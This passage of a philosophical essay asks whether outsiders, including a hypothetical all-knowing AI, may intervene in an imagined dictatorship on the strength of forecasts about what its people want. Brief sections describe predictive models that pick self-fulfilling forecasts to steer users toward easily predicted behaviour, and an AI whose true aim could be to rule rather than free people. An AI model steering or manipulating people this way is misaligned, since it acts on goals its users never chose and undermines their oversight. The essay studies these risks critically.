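Suppose Lorne asks Torvians what they want in place of the general. Many will never have had a reason to choose between a parliament, a reformed council and a loose federation of valleys. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a large body of psychological research suggesting that people often form preferences while choosing, rather than consulting ones they already had. People judge the same medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. After a choice, they tend to value the chosen option more than before, particularly if their original preference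 was weak. A system that held long conversations with a hundred thousand Torvians would therefore help create some of the opinions it recorded.

What is true of one undecided person may be truer of a people, whose members have to decide together. Walzer's example is Nicaragua. The Sandinistas, a left-wing rebel movement, had fought the Somoza government for years, and in August and September 1978 they lost a round of open civil war. They resumed fighting in the summer of 1979 and won. In between, they regrouped and rearmed, with some help from abroad. They also negotiated with other opponents of the regime to broaden their coalition, and their new partners made them commit fairly explicitly to the kind of government they would set up.

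Luban thought foreigners should have intervened in 1978 to save the rebels from defeat. Walzer replied that this would have cut the bargaining short, and that the intervening state and whichever rebel faction it favored would then have determined the character of the new regime. He makes the same point about democratic or feminist movements in his imaginary Algeria. These movements would have to compromise on the way to power and would be different by the time they won.

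On this account, the question of what Nicaraguans wanted after Somoza had no answer yet in September 1978, even among Nicaraguans, so a foreign minister who asked it then was not ignorant of the answer. The minister could have learned what each faction wanted, but the coalition's terms depended on what each would give up and insist on, which the factions discovered partly by negotiating.

The terms might still have been predictable. A chess master can often tell how a game between two weaker players will end before they have chosen their moves. A sufficiently powerful predictor that knew every negotiator and had read all their letters might have written out the 1979 agreement before the talks began.

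Taylor doubted that anyone could make such predictions reliably, partly because people change the ideas by which they understand themselves. People in the Torvian valleys might end a quarrel by inventing an office that exists in no other country. An observer could predict this only by thinking of the office first. That would be very hard for a political scientist, but perhaps not for a system much more inventive than the negotiators. But if the system then told the negotiators about the office, it would be hard to say whose idea it was.

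The prediction might also be uncertain for reasons that further study can't remove. Suppose the system gives a 40 percent chance to a parliament, 35 percent to a reformed council and 25 percent to a federation, because the result depends on accidents such as which delegate catches influenza. Lorne could impose a parliament as the most likely outcome, but there would be a 60 percent chance that Torvians would have agreed on something else. The system may have all the information that exists about the coming decision and still be unable to determine what it will be.

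In the scenario most favorable to Lorne, the system predicts with certainty, and correctly, that the factions would agree on a parliament with two chambers and an amnesty for junior police officers. Even then, the forecast would not ordinarily count as a decision by Torvians. A court may not skip a trial because the jury is sure to convict. Someone who knows that her neighbor would accept $5,000 for his car may not leave the money on his doorstep and take the car. Predicting a verdict or a sale doesn't change what people are entitled to do the way the actual verdict or sale would.

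The Nicaraguan bargain worked in the same way. By accepting terms, the Sandinistas gave their partners something to hold them to. If a foreign army had installed a government on identical terms in 1978, the factions would have promised each other nothing. Such promises may not last, and two moderates resigned from Nicaragua's new governing junta within a year of the victory. But the moderates' supporters could at least point to terms that the Sandinistas had accepted.

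An observer could therefore know in advance what a people will decide, but not that it *has* decided, because it has not done so yet. Whether Lorne may act on the forecast anyway depends on how much it matters that people make their own decision, and a better forecast would not settle that. By acting, Lorne would also prevent the negotiations, which are the only direct test of the forecast.

Reliable forecasts might even weaken people's ability to decide. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which people make less effort to learn for themselves as AI advice improves. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back readily enough, the general knowledge their effort used to produce eventually disappears. The model isn't about politics, but something similar could happen to negotiation. Torvians who could look up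 the compromise they were going to reach might not bother to argue their way to it, and might be worse at arguing next time.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish a reliable economic forecast, because people would act on it and so change the outcome. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him in 1954. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Simon had learned of the problem from Hayek.

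According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a forecast kept private has no effect on events, but a public one may defeat itself, as when an app reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a forecaster could allow for people's reactions and announce a figure that would still come true.

Suppose 60 percent of Torvians would support a Lornish intervention if nobody published a forecast. Some of them like the idea only while it seems unlikely, and have second thoughts when they hear that most of their neighbors agree. If the announced forecast is *x*, actual support becomes

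0.6 − 0.4(*x* − 0.5)

so support falls by 0.4 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. If Lorne announces the true private figure, 60 percent, support drops to 56 percent and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 56 percent instead, support is 57.6 percent, and the forecast is wrong again. To find an accurate announcement, Lorne must set *x* equal to the support it produces:

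*x* = 0.6 − 0.4(*x* − 0.5)

1.4*x* = 0.8

*x* ≈ 0.571

| Lorne announces | Support becomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 56% | 57.6% |
| 57.1% | 57.1% |

The only accurate forecast Lorne can announce is about 57 percent, but support among Torvians was higher before the announcement. The difference would matter if Lorne had promised to invade only with the support of 58 percent, because it would have had enough support until it published the forecast.

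Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that an accurate announcement exists whenever small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the result. On a square graph with the announced figure along the bottom and the resulting support up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent, accurate announcements lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The line showing the support each announcement would produce runs unbroken from the left side to the right without leaving the square, so it must touch that diagonal somewhere.

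Finding the right figure is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know how people will react and how much they will believe the forecast. If only half of Torvians believe Lorne and the rest ignore it, the effect is half as strong and the accurate announcement rises to about 58.3 percent, just enough for the invasion to go ahead. Lorne would have to know how much Torvians trust its forecasts to make an accurate one.

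An accurate announcement may not exist if people's reactions change abruptly at some threshold. Suppose that any announcement above 50 percent makes the general threaten to shell the border villages, and support drops to 40 percent, while at 50 percent or below he does nothing and support stays at 60. Announcing 60 would then produce 40, announcing 40 would produce 60, and any other figure Lorne announced would also be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

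Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing among forecasts at random and aiming to be right on average. Lorne might toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50 or 51 percent support. Actual support would be 60 percent after an announcement of 50 and 40 percent after an announcement of 51. The average announcement, 50.5 percent, would be close to the average result, 50 percent, but each announcement would be wrong by at least ten points. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also learns from many rounds of forecasting and reaction, and Lorne would presumably invade only once.

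Lorne could avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret, but a cabinet that wants to justify an invasion by what Torvians want will eventually have to say so, and Torvians could guess the forecast when they saw troops gathering at the border. The problem also isn't limited to foreigners, since a Torvian newspaper could move opinion just as much by publishing the same poll. Democracies accept election results as meaningful even though voters see a constant stream of polls.

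### Choosing among true forecasts

More troubling is the case in which several different forecasts would each come true. In the village of ten Torvians described earlier, the retired schoolteacher protested alone because everyone else needed to see at least two others in the square. Their thresholds were:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Now suppose a forecaster they all trust announces the turnout the night before. If the forecast is one, only the schoolteacher goes out. If the forecast is ten, each villager expects nine others, which is enough for everybody, and all ten go out. Only these two forecasts would be accurate. A forecast of three, for example, would be too low because it would also bring out the villager with a threshold of 3.

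The forecaster could know every threshold exactly and still not know what the villagers will do until it has chosen its announcement, and that choice would decide whether there is an uprising. Palacio-Vera finds that when everybody wants to do what others do, an accurate public forecast may be possible even where an accurate private one is not, provided that people believe the forecaster. A press release from a little-known Lornish think tank could not bring a crowd to the square, but one from a system that had been right about everything for ten years probably could.

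*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that predicts share prices for people who trade on its predictions. It could predict a fall, cause a wave of selling and turn out to be right. A model that chooses among such self-fulfilling predictions is acting on the world, possibly in pursuit of something its users never asked for. If users would ignore a forecast they disliked, the model would also have an incentive to look for futures that seem attractive to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a forecaster to reduce its errors: learning how people behave and steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. For example, a forecast that frightened everyone into staying indoors would make their behavior very easy to predict.

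*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses a partial remedy. The forecaster takes the result of its last announcement as fixed, adjusts its forecast to match, and repeats this until the two agree. It doesn't try to steer toward any particular accurate forecast, but the one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the Torvian village, a forecaster that starts from last week's turnout of one will announce one, and the schoolteacher will stand alone again. If it starts from three, it will revise its forecast upward until it reaches ten. The forecaster would be honest in both cases, but the general would much prefer a turnout of one.

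## If outsiders knew everything relevant, would intervention still be wrong?

Suppose Lorne's cabinet knows everything relevant about Torvia, including that the general would flee within four days of an invasion, that the fighting would kill thirty people, that the two thousand prisoners would go home, and that the parliament Torvians elected afterwards would last. Anyone who still thinks Lorne should stay out is relying on a value ground, since they can no longer appeal to ignorance. Philosophers have defended several such grounds. Most still apply under full knowledge, but that knowledge changes how strong they are and what would satisfy them.

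### The chemical in the water

Walzer invented a case in which intervention would involve neither violence nor ignorance. In his imaginary Algeria, revolutionaries come to power promising a secular democracy with equal rights. Their infighting instead produces a military dictatorship and religious republic that brutally represses its opponents and puts women back under the authority of men. The regime has never faced a free election, but it has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. The Swedish government could put a chemical into Algeria's water that would turn everyone who drank it into a Swedish-style social democrat. Algerians would lose their old political and religious culture without missing it, and would gain the knowledge and will to build a state that respected their rights.

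Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than the Algerian regime, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though no individual Algerian chose them from a range of alternatives, and that foreigners' values cannot override them. He admits it may seem paradoxical that people have a right to a state that violates their rights, but he thinks such a state is the only kind these people are likely to call their own. He is defending communal integrity, his term for a community's claim to live under institutions that grow out of its own history and disputes.

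Most readers probably agree with Walzer about the chemical, but perhaps for a different reason. If the Swedish government put it into Stockholm's water instead, to convert the few thousand residents who would prefer a dictator, no foreigner would be interfering and Sweden's institutions would stay as they were. It would still be an outrage, because a government would have replaced people's convictions without asking them. That objection is enough to condemn the Algerian plan too, so readers can agree with Walzer's verdict without accepting his appeal to communal integrity.

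A better test would not involve changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose Lorne has a device that rusts every weapon the Torvian police own and transports the sleeping general to a comfortable villa abroad. Nobody is hurt, every Torvian keeps the same beliefs, and Lorne does nothing more. The device lacks most of what made the chemical shocking. Walzer would presumably still object, as he objected to rescuing the Nicaraguan rebels in 1978, because Torvians would not have won their own fight. But this objection is much weaker, and the prisoners' families might not feel it at all.

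Now suppose the device also sets up a Lornish constitution that Torvians cannot change for twenty years. The new courts and parliament work well, and only experience has changed anyone's beliefs. The objection becomes strong again, and it can now only be about who decides. Walzer therefore seems right that self-determination matters apart from its results, but his example makes it look more important than it is by adding a second wrong, that of altering people's beliefs. The example also obscures the difference between removing an obstacle to a people's choice and making the choice for them.

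Walzer (1989), in *Nation and Universe*, explained more fully why even a wise foreigner should not make that choice. He prefers a version of universalism he finds in the prophet Amos, whose God reminds the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. On this version, liberation is good for every people, but each has its own, and what each builds afterwards will differ. Some universalists believe instead in a single correct account of the good society, which those who know it should spread to everyone else. For Walzer, a few moral laws apply to everyone, and beyond them the law "runs out". On this view, even an outsider who knew everything relevant about Torvia would have no complete blueprint for it, because none exists.

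This is a good answer to someone who wants to design Torvia's constitution from abroad. It helps the general less, because a law against holding two thousand people without trial could plausibly be one of the laws that apply everywhere.

### A refusal that everyone has heard

In Parry's example, which concerns a smaller choice, Vicky refuses Robert's help against her attacker. An outsider who already knew how everything would turn out would not need her opinion as evidence. But she would still have authority over her own life, which is Parry's main reason for respecting her refusal. She may, for instance, have a troubled history with Robert and not want him in particular to defend her. Parry objects to paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good, and even a very well-informed outsider can do that.

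Knowledge makes this objection stronger. If Robert steps in because he misheard Vicky over the traffic, he has made an honest mistake, but if he heard her and understood her reasons, he has decided that her answer does not count. Lorne's cabinet could once have said that it expected Torvians to be grateful, but it loses that excuse if it knows that they have refused.

To illustrate how Parry's weighing of refusals and accepted risks would work, suppose an intervention would benefit a hundred Torvians by 1 unit each and harm innocent bystanders by 40 units in total. For simplicity, assume that refusing the intervention cancels all of a person's benefit and accepting the risk cancels all of a person's harm.

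| What Lorne knows | Benefit that counts | Harm that counts | Is the harm justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred accept | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Seventy refuse | 30 | 40 | No |
| Seventy refuse, but bystanders facing 15 of the harm accept it | 30 | 25 | Yes |

The last row is uncomfortable because Lorne is permitted to invade even though seventy of the hundred people it means to help have told it not to. Parry considers only what individuals can claim. Someone who thinks Torvians have a right to decide collectively would probably say that the seventy had settled the matter. Lorne could know what every Torvian thinks and still have to choose between these views.

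It would also have to decide whose answers to count. Parry illustrates this with a proposal to cap the salaries of British footballers. Fans of the richest clubs would vote against it, fans of all clubs together would vote for it, and the British public would vote against it. No vote can settle which of these groups should decide. In Torvia's case, the possible groups include the prisoners, the whole population, people across the border who might be hit by stray shells, and the Lornish taxpayers who would pay for the war.

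The objection disappears if the right people agree to the intervention. Parry says that the wrong of interfering with someone goes away when that person consents, and that it even seems odd to call it interference. Refusal is therefore a poor basis for a general ban. An outsider who learned that Torvians freely and overwhelmingly wanted it to send its army would have satisfied the objection.

Torvians can't speak freely, however, so Lorne may know only what they would say if they could. Philosophers disagree about how much this hypothetical consent can justify, even when the prediction is accurate. Fabre, whom Parry quotes, thinks an intervener with good reason to presume the victims' consent may act as if they had given it. Renzo gives hypothetical consent less force than actual consent. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent only when they have to. A doctor should be guided by what they know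 of an unconscious patient's religious commitments, but has to ask a patient who is awake, even if the answer is perfectly predictable.

Torvians under the general are more like the unconscious patient, which is a reason to take an accurate prediction seriously. But a perfect predictor could make several different predictions, all of them true. It might predict that 45 percent of Torvians would accept an invasion if asked tonight, 65 percent after a year of reading free newspapers, and 38 percent after an afternoon with people who had lived through an invasion elsewhere. To choose among these, Lorne would have to judge which conditions make an answer most truly the Torvians' own, and a cabinet that wanted the war would probably choose the 65 percent prediction.

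### Makers and takers

People may also care about who runs their institutions, even when the institutions treat them well. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political theorist Anna Stilz (2015) calls people "takers" of their institutions insofar as they benefit from them, and "makers" insofar as they create and sustain them together. She applies the distinction to colonial rule at its best. Late colonial reformers campaigned against forced labor and lynching without objecting to colonies as such, and a League of Nations commission made some colonial powers report on their conduct every year. If these reforms had worked and a colony's people had secure basic rights, they would have little to complain of as takers. Stilz thinks they could still complain as makers, because others would still rule them.

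She doesn't think giving them the vote would fully answer this complaint. In her example, France overthrows the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexes the country, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same vote as a French citizen. France could even hold a referendum on the annexation beforehand in the two countries combined, and win it on French votes alone, without Libya having a separate say.

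Great knowledge could bring foreign rule closer to self-rule than any colonial power managed. Suppose Lorne annexes Torvia, predicts every law that an independent Torvian parliament would pass, and passes the same laws on the same dates. Torvians lose nothing as subjects of these laws, but an example from Stilz's own working life suggests what they would lose as makers of them. If her colleagues had voted on whom to hire and the dean overruled them, she would feel disrespected even if the dean imposed the candidate she had wanted.

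How much Torvians would lose depends partly on how they see their allegiance to a government. Albert Einstein reportedly said that his was a business matter, rather like his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with this attitude would not mind an equally just foreign ruler. Stilz concedes that if most people felt the same way, the objection to well-behaved imperial rule would be much weaker, though she expects most would protest. A fully informed Lorne would know how many Torvians shared Einstein's attitude. So the maker's objection does not come from ignorance, but its strength depends on a fact that an ignorant cabinet could easily get wrong.

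A cabinet that could foresee the future might also use people's eventual approval as an excuse to annex them. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Conditions improved over the following decades, and when Hawaii eventually voted on statehood, 93 percent were in favor. Stilz thinks this widespread support superseded any reason to restore Hawaii's independence. Suppose Lorne knows that Torvians would come to feel the same about Lornish rule in sixty years. Her argument wouldn't justify annexing them now, because it explains only why later generations need not undo a conquest. The plantation owners would have had no better right to overthrow the queen if they had known the result of the vote.

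Stilz also requires that people's support for their institutions be authentic, not the product of fear, indoctrination or manipulation. This condition would be harder to meet if an outsider knew exactly how to make Torvians loyal. Walzer's chemical is the extreme case, since it would produce nearly universal support within hours.

Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, criticizes Stilz for making too much depend on whether people affirm their state, since any disaffected group concentrated in one region could then claim independence. He thinks the wrong of benign colonial rule is better explained by its denying a people the political expression of its shared identity. That objection would also apply if outsiders knew everything relevant, but it assumes that Torvians share an identity, which Luban would question.

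Miller also raises a problem for the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who allowed that an imperial power could settle a people's disputes, "but not in a respectful way". Miller asks why it is more respectful to let a local majority dominate a local minority. If the capital always outvoted the upper valleys, people in the valleys might reasonably wonder what they had gained from the Lornish governor's departure. Christopher Wellman, another philosopher Miller discusses, thinks colonial rule is disrespectful because it implies that the colonized cannot govern themselves properly. An outsider who knew everything might know that this was true of some people. But that may not entitle the outsider to govern them, just as a man's inability to manage his money may not entitle anyone to take it.

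### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of mistake the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that political decisions can be good or bad and that experts may be better at telling which, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to impose duties on others by command. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Patients sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

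Estlund thinks political authority can be justified without actual consent, since most people have never consented to their government. But he thinks the justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some that are mistaken. If one religion were true, its followers would know something important about how to live, but this would not justify their ruling people who reasonably doubted it. Some objections do not count, such as those of people who think their own race should rule. In Torvia, the general's belief that he was born to command would probably not count, while a farmer's doubts about Lornish experts would.

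In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund replied to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had pointed out that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economic experts would. Estlund agreed, but said that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. One difference he sees is that under majority rule people can be on the losing side of each vote, while rule by experts formally and permanently subjects some people to others. Landa and Pevnick (2019), who quote him, grant that this difference may be a good defense of direct democracy, but doubt that the defense carries over so easily to a system in which voters elect others to decide. If they are right, a Torvian parliament would still be partly open to the complaint, though Torvians could at least vote its members out.

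In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says it is enough for his argument that some reasonable citizens *could* doubt who the experts are. The argument would therefore still fully apply if an outsider knew everything but Torvians had no way to tell. If no reasonable person could doubt the outsider's superior knowledge, that part of the argument would fail. Whether an AI could ever show a people that it had such knowledge is a separate question.

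Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, thinks critics have found serious difficulties in Estlund's requirement, including how to separate reasonable from unreasonable views, and he rejects rule by experts for a different reason. He sees no reason why respect for experts should require obedience, since people could show it by listening carefully or awarding trophies. The best case for obeying an expert is that it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A hiker in fog, for example, might do better to obey a guide than to read the map herself. But this works only if she can identify the guide at least as reliably as she can find the path, and Viehoff thinks citizens can seldom identify political experts that well.

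If Torvians could reliably identify an all-knowing outsider, Viehoff's objection would lapse too. They might then have a duty to follow its directions on how to run fair courts or stop a feud between two valleys. But that duty would not by itself entitle the outsider to force them, just as the guide may not usually tie up the hiker and carry her home, even if she is foolish to ignore the guide's advice. Viehoff leaves aside whether expertise can justify coercion.

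It also matters whether the outsider is ruling or rescuing. Robert would need no authority over Vicky to pull her attacker away if she wanted him to. Likewise, Lorne might be justified in using force against the general without having any right to command Torvians. Estlund's question becomes urgent on the fifth day, when the general has gone and somebody has to decide whether to keep the curfew, which policemen to dismiss and whether the council's judges may go on hearing cases.

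One of Estlund's own ideas may help an intervener at that point. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that people can be bound by an authority they never accepted, as if they had accepted it, when refusing would have been morally wrong. He calls this normative consent, and his example is a group that devises a decent jury system in a place with no public criminal justice. A transitional court in the Torvian capital might qualify, and an outsider who knew every relevant fact would be well placed to judge whether it did. But Estlund says the argument is plausible for authority rather than for coercion or other invasive acts, so it could not justify the invasion that made the court possible.

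The jury example also supports the case against intervention in another way. A vigilante who knows that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him, because the trial has moral force even when its verdict is wrong. Foreigners who knew that a people had voted foolishly might likewise be obliged not to interfere. But Estlund thinks a trial has this force partly because it tends to reach correct verdicts through evidence, argument and deliberation. No comparable process produces the general's decrees. Estlund's reasoning therefore gives outsiders a much stronger reason to respect the mistakes of a working democracy than to leave a dictatorship alone.

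The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that the charge of an expert/boss fallacy misses his own case for restricting the vote. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* explains that Brennan believes uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, and that rule by the well informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. He can hold this without claiming that expertise alone entitles anyone to power, if his objection is to letting incompetent people exercise power over everyone else. Such an argument might count against the general in Torvia, and even against some Torvian voters, but it would not transfer their power to Lorne.

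### Power held in reserve

An outsider can threaten a people's freedom without ever doing anything to them. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. Philip Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) applies the idea to whole peoples. In his ideal world of many states, no state dominates its own members, and no people is dominated from outside, whether by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

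By this standard, Lorne's army is already a problem, because it could take the Torvian capital in a week. If Lorne's cabinet learned that Torvians are sensible people with a tradition of consensus, it might be less inclined to invade, but Torvians would depend on its good will just as much as before.

More knowledge could increase Lorne's power over Torvia. Lorne's army does not know which mountain paths are open in April, which colonel has gambling debts or which villages would hide a fugitive, and this ignorance gives Torvians some protection. If Lorne knew all of this, it could conquer Torvia more easily. It might not even need to, because it could bribe the right colonel, start the right rumor in each valley or announce self-fulfilling forecasts that served its interests.

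A fully informed outsider could also change people's minds by telling them the truth. Rafanelli holds that arguing with people gives a foreigner no control over them, but this assumes the foreigner doesn't know in advance what will persuade them. Suppose an outsider knew which true remark, made by which cousin on which evening, would turn each Torvian against the council of elders. The outsider could then get most of the effect of the Swedish chemical without putting anything in the water. This would be less clearly wrong than in Walzer's case, since the Torvians would be responding to truths. But they would have little chance of resisting, and the outsider would have chosen which truths they heard.

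Consent alone doesn't remove domination. If 90 percent of Torvians invited the Lornish army in and then had no means of making it leave, they would have agreed to depend on Lorne's good will. Controls on the army after it arrived would help. For example, the troops could be required to leave within thirty days of a vote in the Torvian parliament, and a third country that wanted them gone could control their fuel supply. Knowing what Torvians want, however completely, could not replace such controls.

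This is a strong objection to an outsider having unchecked power, but an odd one to a particular invasion, because even if Lorne stayed at home, it would still have an army that could take the capital in a week. The general also dominates Torvians far more severely than Lorne does. Both forms of domination violate Pettit's ideal, and a brief intervention followed by a real withdrawal might leave Torvians less dominated overall.

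*The Domination of States (2016)* disputes Pettit's view that only states that represent their people can validly object to outside domination. If Pettit is right, the general's government cannot validly object to Lorne's domination. If unrepresentative states can also object, Torvia can object to Lorne's power over it even while its people are unfree. On either view, Torvians would have good reason to ask what would stop Lorne from coming back.

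### When the results are known

People who value self-rule only for its results would say that Lorne should go in, in the opening case. Mill's doubts would disappear, since the cabinet knows that its help will do good and that the Torvian parliament will last. Stilz describes Buchanan's earlier work as another view of this kind. On that view, a government may rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect them. Stilz objects that this would permit a benevolent empire, but someone who holds the view can reply that there would be nothing wrong with one.

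That may sound shocking, but the shock can be explained in a way that does not help Stilz. Colonial governments claimed to be benevolent. The United States said it was occupying the Philippines for the "happiness" of the people there. In the Congo, which King Leopold of Belgium ran as his private property, officials took families hostage to make men collect rubber, and up to half the population died. Given this history, people are right to distrust anyone who offers to rule others for their own good, and they may still feel that distrust when a philosopher asks them to imagine a ruler who keeps every promise. If so, their feeling that benevolent foreign rule is wrong could rest partly on an unrecognized epistemic ground, namely doubt that the ruler really is benevolent.

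Outsiders who knew everything relevant would also know the harm of staying out, and would find it harder to ignore. Suppose the cabinet can foresee that, without an invasion, the general will rule for another eleven years, three hundred prisoners will die in their cells, and a rebellion that kills four thousand people will then overthrow him. The rebels will set up much the same parliament as Torvians would have elected after an invasion. Anyone who opposes the invasion has to explain why winning that parliament by themselves is worth so many Torvian lives.

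One answer is that Torvians might think it was worth it. Peoples have fought long wars for independence when submission would have been safer. But if Torvians feel this way, Lorne will know it, and their refusal will count against intervening. If they would much rather be rescued, it is hard to see who would benefit from Lorne staying out. The interest in making their own institutions belongs to them. If a foreign cabinet knew they wanted help and left them in prison to protect that interest, it would be putting its own idea of what is good for them above theirs, which is close to what opponents of paternalism dislike in interveners.

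This argument works well against someone who would let the maker's interest override Torvians' known wishes, but it does not show that Lorne may govern them after the general has gone. Estlund's question would still need an answer, and Torvians would still need a way to make the army leave.

Stilz would not defend the general anyway. She thinks self-determination requires institutions that people can freely affirm, which they cannot do without personal security and the freedom to form and express opinions. Torvia has one legal newspaper and two thousand people in prison without trial. Unlike Walzer, she does not think foreigners must presume that such a government fits its people. When basic justice conflicts with people's support for their institutions, she puts justice first. She would even allow foreign rule to continue for a time if independence would bring a regime that oppressed part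 of the population. But she thinks an impartial international body should decide whether it would, since the colonial power has an interest in the answer.

Stilz took a similar position in her later book, *Territorial Sovereignty*. According to De Schutter's review, *Territorial Sovereignty (2021)*, she says that coercing a people is a wrong, but that the benefits may outweigh that wrong when nothing else would protect people and ensure basic justice. De Schutter also reports that she opposes military intervention where there are no human rights violations. So Stilz, one of the strongest defenders of the maker's interest, does not treat it as absolute.

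Full knowledge would sometimes make Stilz's condition harder to meet. A poorly informed cabinet can easily persuade itself that only an invasion will work. If it knew everything relevant, it might discover that the general would release the prisoners if Lorne stopped buying his copper, or that his brother would overthrow him within a year if Lorne quietly offered the family asylum. Her argument would then not support the invasion, because there would be another way.

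In other cases, foresight would let outsiders act sooner. Walzer writes in *Nation and Universe* that he defends self-determination even when he expects people to choose badly, but that he may oppose it where their choices are "sure or virtually sure" to violate critically important moral principles. He also permits forcible interference when innocent people's lives are threatened. Foreigners have rarely been sure of such violations until the killing was under way. Suppose that in February Lorne's cabinet is certain that the general will order a massacre in the upper valleys in March. It would apparently meet Walzer's condition and so be allowed to invade before the general had given the order, or perhaps even thought of it.

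## Would a people have reason to trust an AI that claims to know them?

An AI system that has read everything written in Torvia, and talked privately with a hundred thousand Torvians, announces that seven in ten of them would accept a foreign army to remove the general. It is right, but Torvians don't know that. They now have to judge the AI from outside, as Lorne's cabinet has had to judge them until now. They need to find out whether it knows what it claims to know, and what it is trying to achieve.

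A farmer in the upper valleys can test the system by asking it to predict what she would say about the council's judges. Even if the answer impresses her, it tells her little about whether the system is right about everyone else, because she has never known what the whole country thinks. She can't treat surprise as a warning either, because a true figure can be surprising, as it was to the young Saudi husbands who underestimated support for women's work. The AI's findings would be most useful to Torvians when they contradicted what everybody believed, but Torvians would also find it hardest then to tell them from errors or lies.

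The AI's aims are harder to check than its knowledge. An AI would need to predict Torvians' opinions accurately whether it aimed to free them or to rule them, so its accuracy is almost no evidence of which aim it has. Someone also had to choose the values it acts on. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that developers who were certain of the right values could justify their choice by showing that those values were right. Reasonable people disagree about values, so developers lack this justification, and the usual democratic proposal is to give everyone affected a say instead. If Lornish engineers chose the AI's values, Torvians could fairly ask why those engineers should decide how much disorder a free press is worth. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or votes would be enough alone, and suggest combining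 them, with safeguards against anyone monopolizing AI.

The AI could learn everything about Torvians without becoming any easier for them to judge. The further its abilities exceeded theirs, the less they could check. This objection would still hold if the AI's knowledge were perfect, so it counts as a value ground by the test of supposing the outsider's ignorance away. It is an odd one, though, because it would disappear if Torvians learned enough about the AI.

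### Authority as a service

Estlund asked what makes an expert a boss. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives one answer that does not depend on consent. *The Problem of Authority* addresses, according to its abstract, "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". On Raz's service conception, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have.

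*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out two main conditions. The first is that people are likely to do better by following the authority's directives than by working out for themselves what they have reason to do. The Torvian baker already has reason to keep his children safe and to get his brother out of prison. If he would do better at both by letting the AI tell him which streets to avoid and when to petition a judge, the AI meets this condition. The second is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it oneself. That is probably true of which streets to avoid, but not of whom to marry, and perhaps not of whether to join a rebellion.

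Raz thinks that when an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces a person's own reasoning instead of being weighed along with it, much as a court's ruling replaces the two sides' arguments. The authority must base its directives mainly on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. An AI that gave Torvians orders for the sake of Lorne's copper mine would break this rule.

Raz's theory seems to favor a superhuman AI, and critics have complained that it favors clever rulers in general. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's first condition gives no reason to deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the theory can't fully explain why people should obey democratic decisions, because the authority of those decisions doesn't come entirely from their soundness.

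But Raz also requires an authority to be knowable. If people have no reliable way to tell that a body meets the conditions, he writes, their "belief in its authority is haphazard". On this view, even an AI that would serve Torvians perfectly has no authority over them unless they could discover this by a reasonable inquiry.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) shows that Raz did not consistently require subjects to be able to recognize an authority. Elsewhere Raz defends a government's authority over citizens who could never accept its justification, such as Nazis and religious extremists. "They are the people we need a government to control," he says. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose. If subjects must be able to recognize an authority, they are still using their own judgment when they obey it, but a government has no authority over people whom no argument would convince. If recognition isn't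 necessary, an AI could have authority over a whole people who could never tell it from a fraud.

The second choice looks much worse for an AI than for the governments Raz was defending. When a few extremists reject a decent government, their neighbors can still see how it behaves and vote it out if it becomes cruel. If no Torvian can assess the AI, nobody can provide that check. The general, too, could claim an authority that his subjects cannot recognize, and Torvians would have no way to tell his claim from the AI's.

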